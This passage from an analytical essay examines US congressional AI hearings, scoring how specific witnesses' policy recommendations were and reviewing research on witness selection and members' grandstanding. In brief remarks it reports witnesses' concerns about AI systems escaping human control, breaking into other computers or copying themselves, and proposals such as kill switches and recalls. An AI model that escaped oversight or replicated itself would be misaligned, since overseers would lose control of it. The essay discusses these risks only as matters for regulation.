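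Yet the committee had already approved a proposal a week earlier, the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of the budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the transcript of the hearing, shows that the ban dominated the session. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, said the hearing was planned before the vote but had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium".

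Several Democrats, including Kathy Castor and Yvette Clarke, complained that the discussion came after the vote. Clarke thought it would have been more useful before. Obernolte replied that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months. He also feared that state laws would interfere with the committee's plan to spend $500 million on technology for the federal government. He hoped the pause on state laws would last months, not years, but thought a long one would motivate everyone to negotiate.

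Members could be exact about some things because they had a text to argue over. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said the ban would stop states from enforcing any AI rules to protect children. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican and former police officer, pointed to about three pages of exceptions and asked whether states could still keep children safe. Thierer said states could use laws that didn't single out AI. A lawyer could settle much of this disagreement by reading the provision, but couldn't settle a disagreement about whether regulation harms innovation that way.

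The witnesses' other suggestions were less specific. Marc Bhargava, of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, offered "a few concrete recommendations", but none of the four scores above 2. He said that investors should demand transparency and ethical standards from young companies, and that industry, universities and civil society should write standards together. He also recommended "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products while the government watches, along with pilot programs and public research money.

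Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, got a firmer answer from Bhargava. She asked whether model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, limitations and training data, should be voluntary, compulsory for high-risk uses, or compulsory for the whole industry. Bhargava had called them an industry best practice in his opening statement. He now said the government should require them, provided the requirement was minimal, though he didn't say which developers it should cover. The four-point score doesn't reflect this important change from a voluntary practice to a legal duty.

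Witnesses did not always give specific answers to specific questions. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked Thierer whether the government should create a voluntary label certifying that AI systems were safe and reliable, and what its main elements might be. His answer, which scores 0, was that the task force's report contained a variety of good ideas and that America should prefer flexible rules to European ones.

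Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, spent her opening statement describing harms and defending state laws. She made most of her requests in reply to questions from Democrats. She wanted chatbots to remind people they were talking to a machine, AI developers to disclose their training data, and data centers to report their power and water use. When Schrier asked which protections should come next, Kak called for "bright-line rules" against the worst abuses. She gave deepfakes as the model for such rules but didn't list any other practices.

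### September 2025: a hearing before a markup

The House Judiciary subcommittee responsible for AI took up state laws again on September 18, 2025, in a hearing published as *AI at a Crossroads*. The ten-year ban had failed by then, and Republicans were considering what to try next, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, said the country could not develop the next generation of AI under "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". Akin Gump reported that he described the hearing as "perhaps the last" before a markup.

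This agenda was much narrower than the one in May. It concerned preemption, and Issa's remark about a markup gave witnesses a reason to tell the committee what to write. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) page lists four witnesses: Thierer, David Bray of the Stimson Center, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and the law professor Neil Richards. The first three argued for preemption. The opposing side wanted to keep state safeguards and the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* reports that testimony also included a warning that broad preemption would be "reckless".

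In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly. According to Akin Gump's account of the hearing, Thierer said Congress could pause state AI rules in general or override only those on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) and algorithmic bias. It could also set up a federal working group under NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to coordinate federal and state policy.

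The table shows scores for the main requests from the two hearings. The May scores are based on what witnesses said aloud. The September scores cover only Thierer's requests and are rougher because they are based on Akin Gump's summary.

| Hearing | Recommendation | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Sean Heather, US Chamber of Commerce: avoid European-style regulation and promote innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
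| May | Bhargava: sandboxes, pilot programs and public research money | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| May | Bhargava, answering Lee: AI developers must provide simple model cards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| May | Kak: AI developers must disclose their training data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| May | Thierer: states must pause AI-specific regulation but may apply general laws | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sept. | Thierer: states must pause AI regulation in general | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
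| Sept. | Thierer: states may not regulate frontier models or algorithmic bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sept. | Thierer: a working group under NIST to coordinate federal and state AI policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Thierer's May proposal earns the point for scope because he distinguished the laws it would stop from those it would leave alone, although he didn't say how long the pause should last. His best score in September was the same. The September hearing also gave the committee a choice between a broad measure and narrower ones, which helps anyone about to draft a bill. But the failure of the ten-year ban over the summer may explain this as well as the agenda does, since it gave supporters of preemption good reason to look for a narrower version.

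Thierer's record also suggests that a hearing's agenda has limited influence on what witnesses propose. In April he had given the Science Committee an eight-part plan at its hearing on DeepSeek, including a national framework that would preempt or pause state and local AI rules. He made much the same request at hearings about Chinese competition, American regulation and preemption. Witnesses from advocacy groups and think tanks often arrive with a settled position that they can fit to almost any subject the chair picks.

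### The argument for exploring first

A legislature that writes a rule before it understands the problem may write a bad one. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (Patashnik, 2019) lists the tasks of policy analysis in order: define the problem, gather evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, predict outcomes, face trade-offs and, finally, decide. Patashnik describes the process as iterative, so a committee may return to the problem after looking at possible solutions. By this list, a committee may have done its part of the work well even if its hearing produces no proposal.

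The supply of ready-made proposals may also be small at first. In a draft paper on academic witnesses, Dye predicts that academics will make up a larger share of the experts at hearings when an issue is new to Congress, and that this share will fall as other people produce expertise that policymakers can use directly. If this is right, early hearings rely more on people who know the subject but may not have worked out what a law should say.

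The long-run figures partly support this view. Science and technology hearings focused less on solutions over time, but the share that were exploratory rose by about 2 percentage points with each Congress, and the number of witnesses held steady. Social welfare hearings, by contrast, lost slightly more than one witness per hearing with each Congress and became more one-sided. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones suggest in LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* that science and technology could offer lessons for other areas. They write in their chapter that the decline in solution-focused hearings is "not in itself negative", although they think the changes across all issues have left Congress less able to make policy.

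Exploring first was reasonable in 2016, when Congress had barely discussed AI. It is harder to defend as the main business of hearings in 2025, when Congress had spent years defining problems and still had few finished alternatives to compare. The House task force had by then produced a 273-page report with 85 recommendations, as Thierer reminded the subcommittee in May. Frank Pallone's opening statement, which Schrier read for him, complained that the report offered only "broad-stroke concepts" without worked-out legislation.

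AI does give committees new reasons to return to studying the problem. Bhargava told the subcommittee that models were changing every three to six months, and concluded that Congress should set up general processes for transparency and testing instead of detailed technical rules. Congress can still specify who must test a model and who sees the results. A committee that waits for the technology to settle may never choose among proposals.

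The May hearing does not fit the argument for patience. According to Pallone's statement, the task force had recommended studying preemption and advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it did override state laws. The committee approved the ten-year ban first and held its hearing on the problem a week later. When the hearing began, the budget bill was already before the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for floor debate.

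## Witnesses: who is invited and what they recommend

Once a chair has chosen a hearing's subject, the next decision is whom to invite. Ban and colleagues find that by 2018 the number of witnesses testifying before Congress had fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, when the House alone heard 29,665 in two years. Hearings in their data, which run from 1960 to 2018, averaged about ten witnesses, while the AI hearings scored so far had four or five. With so few witnesses, a single invitation can change much of what a committee hears.

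### Who testifies

Ban and colleagues sorted the witnesses into 18 types by the organization each represented. The table lists six types and their shares of all witnesses. The last column covers only House hearings about existing or possible legislation, and shows whether each type makes up more of the panel when there is a bill or when there isn't.

| Type of witness | Example | Share of all witnesses | Larger share at |
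|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | Department of Defense | 25% | Non-referral hearings |
| Membership associations | Veterans of Foreign Wars | 9% | Referral hearings |
| Corporations | Ford | 9% | Non-referral hearings |
| Think tanks and universities | MIT | 8% | Non-referral hearings |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Commerce | 6% | Referral hearings |
| Labor unions | AFL-CIO | 2% | Referral hearings |

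State and local governments supplied another 11 percent of witnesses, and Congress, including its support agencies, supplied 10 percent. Federal officials dominate the panels at the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, while businesses are more prominent at Energy and Commerce, which has held several of the AI hearings described above.

Ban and colleagues explain the last column by what the chair wants to learn. A chair without a bill wants to know how a policy might work, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or fight it. Unions and associations can speak for many of the people that bill would affect. Referral hearings also have more witnesses, from a wider range of organizations.

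### Measuring expertise by keywords

Political scientists call testimony "analytical information" when it contains checkable statements about a policy's causes or effects, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. To measure it in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, Ban and colleagues drew up a list of 134 items, mostly word stems such as "estim", "compar" and "cost", along with the dollar and percent signs. A witness's score is the share of their words that match the list.

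To check the keyword scores against human judgment, two trained students compared 1,000 pairs of passages and chose the more analytical one in each. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the scores. That is good enough for comparing large groups of witnesses, but not for judging one person's testimony.

Federal officials and researchers had the highest scores, while private citizens and representatives of religious organizations had the lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an official would use 32 more keywords than a private citizen.

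A witness can get a high keyword score without proposing anything, as the three invented statements used earlier to explain the four-point measure show. "We need guardrails on AI" scored 0 for concreteness, but one of its five words, "need", is on the list, so its keyword score is 20 percent. The statement that AI developers should publish the results of their safety tests also gets 20 percent. The licensing rule, the only concrete proposal of the three, contains no keywords.

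One of the highest-scoring remarks in the data came from a witness who was only trying to clarify a question about "higher costs". A single sentence is an unfair test of a method designed for whole testimonies, and Ban and colleagues don't claim that their method finds proposals. But we can't tell from their results whether officials and researchers make more recommendations than other witnesses, or more precise ones.

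### Experts testify before there is a bill

These findings suggest that committees hear the most from officials and researchers when there is no bill text for them to examine. An economist at a non-referral hearing might be able to estimate what a licensing threshold would cost, but nobody has proposed a threshold yet. By the time a bill contains one, more of the witnesses come from groups that want to support or oppose it.

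The problem is who gets invited, since a bill doesn't seem to make witnesses talk less analytically. When Ban and colleagues compared witnesses of the same type and controlled for other differences between hearings, a bill raised the keyword share by only 0.05 percentage points. Interest groups don't necessarily give worse advice on a text, either. Nodurft's comments on the draft guidance for federal agencies, on behalf of technology vendors, were among the most detailed at any of the hearings scored here. Referral hearings may lack independent experts more than they lack detail. Committee staff can also consult researchers privately, which witness lists don't record.

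Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* finds a similar sequence over the life of an issue. He identified 22,747 academic researchers from universities with the highest level of research activity who testified between 1969 and 2021. He left out university presidents and deans, who usually speak for their institutions. The researchers appeared at 21 percent of hearings and made up 18 percent of the panel when they did, or just under 4 percent of the average panel.

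Dye measured the novelty of each hearing by comparing a short summary of it with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. He used three measures:

- the number of words that had never appeared in an earlier summary, as "blockchain" once hadn't in summaries of hearings on finance
- how often the summary's words had appeared before
- how far its meaning was from that of hearings in the previous five Congresses, according to a language model that represents texts as lists of numbers

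All three supported Dye's hypothesis that academics' share of the panel falls as a subject becomes familiar. The predicted academic share was about six percentage points higher for a hearing well above average in novelty of meaning than for one well below average. These predictions are for the House Science Committee, where academics are probably more common than elsewhere, so the difference may be smaller in other committees.

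Dye's explanation is that universities reward original research whether or not any politician wants it, so some academics will already have studied a problem when Congress discovers it. Think tanks need to show donors that they influence policy, and agencies need political support, so both tend to wait until an issue looks likely to last. In Dye's data, think tanks and federal agencies have smaller shares at novel hearings. This counts against the simpler explanation that committees want more experts of every kind when they face an unfamiliar issue.

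Dye's results also support the finding about bills. With novelty held constant, the odds that a witness was an academic were about 30 percent lower at hearings on a bill than at other hearings. Academics are therefore most likely to be invited when an issue is new and nobody has written a bill about it, which is also when it is hardest to say exactly what a law should require.

Party politics also affects which experts testify. When the president's party doesn't control the House, the share of federal officials at House hearings on legislation falls by 2.6 percentage points, according to Ban and colleagues. Think tanks and universities gain about two points, and witnesses from within Congress gain about one. The drop in officials is concentrated in subjects the president emphasizes in State of the Union addresses. Ban and colleagues suggest that committees don't want to give a rival administration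 a platform, even though its officials know the most about how a law would work in practice.

The House Oversight hearing of December 2023 fits this pattern, although one hearing can't confirm it. Republicans controlled the House, the subject was a Democratic president's AI policy, and none of the five witnesses was a federal official. Nobody from the White House budget office was there to say which of the changes the witnesses proposed to its draft guidance were workable.

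### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study emerging technologies and other scientific matters. Committees could request reports, though individual members could not. OTA staff also helped committees find scientists and make sense of competing expert opinions. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, led by Speaker Newt Gingrich, ended the office's funding as part of a plan to shrink the government.

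Ban and colleagues used the OTA's closure to test whether internal expertise affects whom committees invite. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on science and on energy and commerce asked the OTA for 55 reports, while the Small Business Committee asked for one. The researchers compared changes in the two heavy users' witness lists with those in other House committees' lists over six Congresses, three before the closure and three after. This method removes the effect of anything that changed all committees equally.

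The share of the two committees' witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees, and the decline lasted. Inviting more outside scientists could have helped replace the advice the committees had lost, but Ban and colleagues suggest that they had lost the people who knew which experts to invite. Congress also cut committee staff in 1995, so fewer people were left to search for experts.

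The comparison rests on only two committees. Anything else that changed in both in 1995, such as new chairs with different priorities, could have produced the same result. The effect is also small in absolute terms. Researchers made up 7.3 percent of witnesses before the reform, so a 24 percent drop means roughly one fewer researcher per 57 witnesses. That can't explain much of the shortage of concrete proposals at AI hearings. The loss of the OTA's own reports may matter more, but witness lists don't capture it.

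Congress still has three support agencies. The Congressional Research Service explains policy questions to members, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programs. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team, whose work includes technology assessments of the kind the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced. Committees also have their own professional staff, but Eddie Bernice Johnson, then chair of the House Science Committee, said in 2019 that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA".

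### Six Senate hearings on AI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired them. To find out how witnesses and senators understood AI and who had shaped that understanding, Leach marked passages of one to six lines in about 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into themes.

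Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, counting ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight are labeled as technology industry only, including executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA. Two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, are labeled as both academic and industry. The others include three academics, three representatives of media companies or their trade associations, and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

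The remaining four testified at the last hearing, in September 2024. Hendrix lists a former Google researcher and a former OpenAI employee among them. The appendix labels 13 of the 21 witnesses as past or present members of the industry. But a former employee may have come to criticize the company, so the eight are a better measure of industry representation. They make up 38 percent of the witnesses, still far above the 9 percent who came from corporations of all kinds between 1960 and 2018.

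None of the 21 witnesses was a federal official, though officials normally make up a quarter of all witnesses. Party rivalry doesn't explain their absence, since Democrats controlled both the Senate and the White House. Some gap is expected, because the long-run average includes many hearings about agencies' budgets and performance, where officials are the obvious witnesses. Still, a committee considering licenses or safety tests could have asked an agency whether it had the staff to administer them.

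Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that future systems could help to cure cancer and address climate change, while acknowledging that current ones couldn't. Leach argues that senators tended to drop such qualifications.
- AI is inevitable. NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
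- American AI serves American values. Witnesses contrasted a market-driven American approach with a state-driven Chinese one, and senators worried about China spreading its system through AI. Leach calls this "AI nationalism".

These beliefs could discourage concrete proposals. A senator who thinks a technology can't be stopped has less reason to write a rule that would slow it down, and one who thinks regulation is Chinese or European may not want any rule. But Leach's account is one reader's interpretation. She read the transcripts looking for ways industry shapes how people see their own interests, and she supports each theme with selected quotations, without counting how often people raised or contradicted it.

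Leach also treats the predicted benefits as hype and describes AI models as machines that copy and predict without learning anything. AI's progress has made those doubts outdated. But her argument about influence doesn't depend on them, because senators could neglect AI's present harms or rely too much on companies for information even if the technology works as promised.

The claim that belief in AI's inevitability kept senators from considering strong rules is harder to defend. Leach cites Blumenthal's remark in July 2023 that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen. But Blumenthal had opened the same hearing by calling for a regulatory agency, licenses for companies doing high-risk development, and independent testing.

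### Three witnesses in July 2023

The hearing took place on July 25, 2023, a few days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted the hearing to move from general principles to specific recommendations that could go into "real laws".

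The three witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, helped to develop the methods behind modern AI. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the senators in a written statement that he had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

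The table shows scores for the main requests made by Amodei, Bengio and Russell. The comparison favors Amodei because his scores draw on his written statement, while Bengio's and Russell's cover only what they said aloud.

| Witness | Recommendation | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Developers' AI models must pass safety tests before release, with NIST overseeing the process | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
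| Amodei | Companies developing frontier AI must store their models under strict cybersecurity standards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bengio | "People and organizations" need licenses, with duties to assess harm and allow audits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bengio | Companies should stop releasing large pretrained models for anyone to download and modify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bengio | Social media companies must restrict accounts to people who have proved their identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
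| Russell | People have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Russell | A kill switch must be activated if an AI system breaks into other computers or copies itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Russell | A company must withdraw an AI system that breaks set rules until it can show this won't happen again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to see whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He expected models to be able to fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards. He therefore wanted tests at regular points during training as well as before release, with biological and other national security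 risks as the first priority.

Amodei's score of 4 is generous, and his spoken testimony alone would score 3. He asked for tests of "new and more powerful models" in one place and "all models" in another, and the "certain standards" they would have to meet had yet to be written. He suggested NIST as the overseeing agency, but when he spoke to the senators, he said he didn't mind whether they created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, provided they acted quickly.

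Russell's recall rule would remove a system from the market after it had violated a ban, such as one on helping terrorists build biological weapons, whereas Amodei's tests would keep a dangerous model from being released. Russell thought the rule would also lead companies to fund safety research, because a company that could suddenly lose its product would have a strong reason to spend money on understanding how it worked. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into startups trying to build human-level AI, an amount no government agency could match.

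The recall rule also shows why a specific proposal isn't always a good one. Russell's list of violations included defaming real people. A chatbot with millions of users may well say something false about somebody every day, so a strict reading could force every chatbot off the market. Russell anticipated the objection that such behavior was too hard to prevent and said this was "no excuse". A committee would need to decide whether a single violation should trigger a recall.

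The two proposals are compatible. Amodei agreed that the government would need some way to recall models, because the science of testing was young and tests would sometimes pass a dangerous model. He also warned that, without better measurement, any approval process would be a "rubber stamp". By the end of the afternoon, the committee had most of the elements of a bill combining his tests with Russell's recalls.

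Bengio focused on research and international cooperation. He wanted several secure laboratories, jointly overseen by allied countries, to work on defenses against AI systems that had escaped human control. He also wanted spending on safety to at least match global spending on making AI more capable. By Russell's figure, that would be about $120 billion a year, but Bengio didn't say who should pay. His most precise idea, identity checks for social media accounts, came up in an answer about elections and would regulate social media companies, not AI developers.

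Near the end of the hearing, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and the subcommittee's ranking member, asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell recommended creating a regulatory agency and removing systems that behaved unacceptably. Bengio endorsed both and added heavy investment in safety. Amodei recommended testing and auditing. The academics largely agreed with the company executive, and their answers here were no more specific than his.

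Some of the most usable details came from the chair, Blumenthal. He pointed out that AI companies, unlike aviation companies, had no duty to report dangerous failures, and asked whether the witnesses would support one. According to the transcript, all three nodded, and Amodei and Russell went on to explain how such a duty would fit with their own proposals. A count of witnesses' proposals would miss this idea because the chair raised it.

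Witnesses' suggestions also seem to have reached the subcommittee's drafts. Blumenthal said that testimony at earlier hearings had led him and Hawley to introduce a bill denying AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms. In September, after the two had written a broader framework for AI legislation, he said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others" (quoted in Ban, Park and You, *Hearings on the Hill*). He was thanking witnesses when he said this and had reason to give them generous credit. Comparing the framework with the hearing transcripts would provide better evidence.

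### Whether companies prefer vague rules

Leach argues that industry witnesses present AI as so fragile that it needs "highly limited and permissive governance". She draws on the legal scholar Ari Waldman's book *Industry Unbound*, which describes how technology companies used vague statements about shared values to weaken privacy law. Waldman found that executives at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020 all presented privacy as a matter of user choice and control, a framing that left the companies free to keep collecting data.

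Evidence that companies want light regulation doesn't by itself show that they want vague regulation. A permissive rule can be precise. The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws would have favored AI companies, but it was clear enough about who would have to stop doing what. Vague rules also carry a risk for companies, because a strict agency might later interpret them against the companies.

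Some of the witnesses' recommendations seem vague. NVIDIA's Vasishta made a general request for research support, and Goodloe called for unspecified "new safeguards". Christina Montgomery of IBM called for "precision regulation" at the first of the six Senate hearings. In the passage Leach quotes, she meant regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, but she did not specify which uses.

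Other company witnesses have asked for specific and burdensome rules. Altman proposed licensing for the developers of powerful models. Amodei, speaking at one of the six hearings Leach studied, wanted mandatory tests that could block his own company's products. He wrote that strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development, which "may be a necessary outcome". These proposals are hard to reconcile with the view that industry witnesses always defend unrestricted development.

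Self-interest may still explain part of it. Anthropic was already testing its models for biological risks and adopting the cybersecurity practices it recommended, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that hadn't started. Hawley pressed Amodei on Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent, because he feared that a few large companies would control AI. Rules that only well-funded developers can meet might have that effect. But Russell, who had no AI company to protect, also supported licensing and independent testing.

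The record fits a narrower version of the charge, that companies are precise about duties that fall on others or that they already perform. Nodurft's members sell technology to the government, and his detailed requests concerned how agencies should buy and use it. Amodei was most precise about testing, which Anthropic already did, and less precise about fraud. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked him what rules would stop criminals from using AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money, he said he favored stronger protections but it was up to Congress to work out the best measure.

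Amodei also hesitated over a detail of his own proposal. Blumenthal had heard that one company used graduate students to test for biological dangers while Anthropic used leading experts, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but added that fixed requirements might matter less than a process that could change as people learned more. This was a reasonable answer because tests go out of date, but a changeable process would also give a company more room to argue about what the law required.

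## Questions: five-minute rounds, speeches and requests for specifics

Blumenthal asked about one detail of Amodei's testing proposal and found out where it was unfinished. Exchanges like that take time, but each member has only a few minutes to talk, ask questions and listen to the answers, and then a colleague usually changes the subject.

### What a member does with five minutes

In the House, the five minutes cover both the member's remarks and the witnesses' answers. A member who talks for two minutes and then asks three witnesses the same question leaves each a minute to reply. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park calls the limit a "budget constraint", because members who spend time on a political message have less left for learning about a policy.

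Roll Call's *It's an empty room and hardly anyone's watching* describes a House Oversight Committee hearing on the response to Hurricane Ida, which about 90 people were watching online. When the head of the federal disaster agency testified, Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, spoke about the border, inflation and Afghanistan. Connolly responded by citing the crises that President Biden had inherited. He then asked the agency head whether a failure to fund the government would cause a crisis for her agency, and she said it would.

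To find out who makes such speeches, Park collected transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Removing witness testimony and procedural remarks left 1,026,677 statements by members. Hundreds of online workers compared 3,000 sampled passages in random pairs and chose the one in each pair that seemed more like grandstanding and less fact-based. Park trained a computer model on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 (most information-seeking) to 100 (most grandstanding). She summarized her method for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public.

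Members with little power over legislation had higher scores. Minority party members averaged about three points more than majority members, and the gap was wider when the majority party also held the White House. Scores were higher among rank-and-file members of four powerful committees, including those on taxes and spending, where chairs introduce most of the important bills. They were also higher on committees on foreign affairs and national security, subjects the president dominates.

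The same member could grandstand more or less as circumstances changed. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had an average grandstanding score of 54.78 in 1999–2000, when his party was in the minority, and 47.66 when it was in the majority. Members with more extreme views didn't grandstand more than others. Park concludes that grandstanding is largely a strategic choice by people who can't expect to pass much legislation. Many members at an AI hearing are in that position, although science and technology hearings had the lowest average scores.

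Park's scores are relative, so they don't measure what share of a hearing goes to speeches. They also count taking a position on policy as grandstanding, so a member who spends five minutes arguing for a detailed licensing rule could get a high score despite putting a concrete proposal on the record.

In later research, Park found that grandstanding tends to go with electoral success. According to Roll Call, members whose grandstanding score rose by more than 10 points from one Congress to the next increased their vote share by 6.6 percent on average, after controlling for factors such as seniority and the district's party leanings. Few members changed that much, and the finding is a correlation. Park treats a member's speeches in hearings as a sign of how much political messaging the member does elsewhere, and doesn't think voters are watching the hearings themselves.

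Other research that Roll Call cites found that skill at passing laws had no significant effect on vote share in general elections, though it helped a little in primaries. If both findings are right, members have little electoral reason to use their five minutes to improve a bill.

### Party differences in questions

*C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) presents a larger dataset that also covers the Senate and separates questions from answers. It contains more than 3 million utterances (uninterrupted stretches of speech by one person) from 16,130 hearings between 2003 and 2022. A language model labeled utterances as questions or answers and was right 87 percent of the time on a hand-labeled sample.

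The researchers then tested whether another model could identify a questioner's party from the wording of a question, with speakers' names removed. It was right 59 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for always guessing the party that asked more questions. The witnesses' answers gave much weaker clues to the questioner's party.

The results varied widely between committees. Among committees that have held AI hearings, the model beat the simple guess by almost 10 percentage points for House Energy and Commerce but by less than one point for Senate Commerce. The model also did little better than the simple guess for authorization hearings, which Rudra and colleagues associate with technical policy work. This fits the finding that members grandstand less when they have a proposal to discuss.

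Democrats and Republicans may word their questions differently because they sincerely want to know different things, so the difference doesn't show that members are making speeches. The dataset also doesn't show whether a question produced a usable recommendation or affected a law. Finding that out requires reading transcripts.

### Thirteen senators and three witnesses

On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal opened the first of his subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings. He said the series was "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript. The witnesses were Altman, Montgomery and Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had founded AI companies. Thirteen senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds instead of five-minute ones. The hearing lasted nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for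 increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

The subject changed with almost every senator. Hawley asked about elections and advertising, Dick Durbin about legal liability, and Marsha Blackburn about songwriters. Amy Klobuchar covered false information about polling places, the survival of local newspapers, and a bill on access to social media data. Lindsey Graham ended his turn by giving Altman one minute to explain how AI would change warfare.

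The table sorts eight questions from Hendrix's transcript into four types. A question counts as an invitation to agree, rather than a yes-or-no question, if it makes clear which answer the senator wants. The questions are hand-picked, so they don't show how common each type was.

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to agree | Blumenthal: are transparency, accountability and limits on use a good starting point? | All three witnesses agreed |
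| Invitation to agree | Graham: is an agency that is "more nimble and smarter than Congress" the best overseer? | Altman would be "enthusiastic" |
| Yes or no | Graham: should an agency regulate the technology? | Montgomery: "I don't think so" |
| Yes or no | Blackburn: will OpenAI commit to getting artists' consent before training on their work? | Altman said that its music model wasn't a product |
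| Request for explanation | Durbin: why is a large company asking for regulation? | Montgomery said that IBM depended on public trust |
| Request for explanation | Mazie Hirono: what counts as a harmful request to a chatbot? | Altman listed violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content |
| Request for a specific rule | John Kennedy: which two or three reforms would you make? | Eight recommendations |
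| Request for a specific rule | Jon Ossoff: which systems should a law cover? | Altman suggested thresholds of computing power or capability |

Requests for explanation helped senators understand the technology, which was one purpose of the hearing. Invitations to agree added less, because witnesses could accept Blumenthal's three principles without saying what any of them would require. Marcus made this point when he said that everyone wanted transparency and the real question was how to enforce it.

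Yes-or-no questions can also give a misleading picture of a witness's views. When Montgomery tried to explain why she opposed a new agency, Graham interrupted her. She finished during the next senator's turn, while answering a question about European law. She said that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that she didn't want to delay action on present risks. Later, Cory Booker described a nimble monitoring agency and asked whether she could imagine the need for one. "Oh, absolutely," she said. A same-day memorandum by Akin Gump (2023) records only her opposition, so anyone using it to count support for an agency would miss her answer to Booker.

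### "If you were queen or king for a day"

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI but might still regulate it in a way that damaged it, and that some people in the field might use AI to kill everyone. He then asked what "two or three reforms, regulations, if any" they would make if they were queen or king for a day.

Montgomery began with transparency and explainability. Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency, and she said companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform. She then recommended rules for particular uses of AI. Kennedy asked whether Congress should permit some uses and forbid others, and she replied that it first needed to define the riskiest ones. Kennedy then told Marcus, "please don't just use concepts. I'm looking for specificity."

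The table shows scores for the three answers. An element in one part of an answer can count toward another part. For example, the agency Marcus proposed counts as the enforcer of his safety review.

| Witness | Recommendation | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Companies must disclose their training data and their models' performance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
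| Montgomery | Companies must assess the impact of the riskiest uses, once Congress has defined them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Marcus | Products must pass a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before widespread release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Marcus | An agency must monitor products after release and may recall them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
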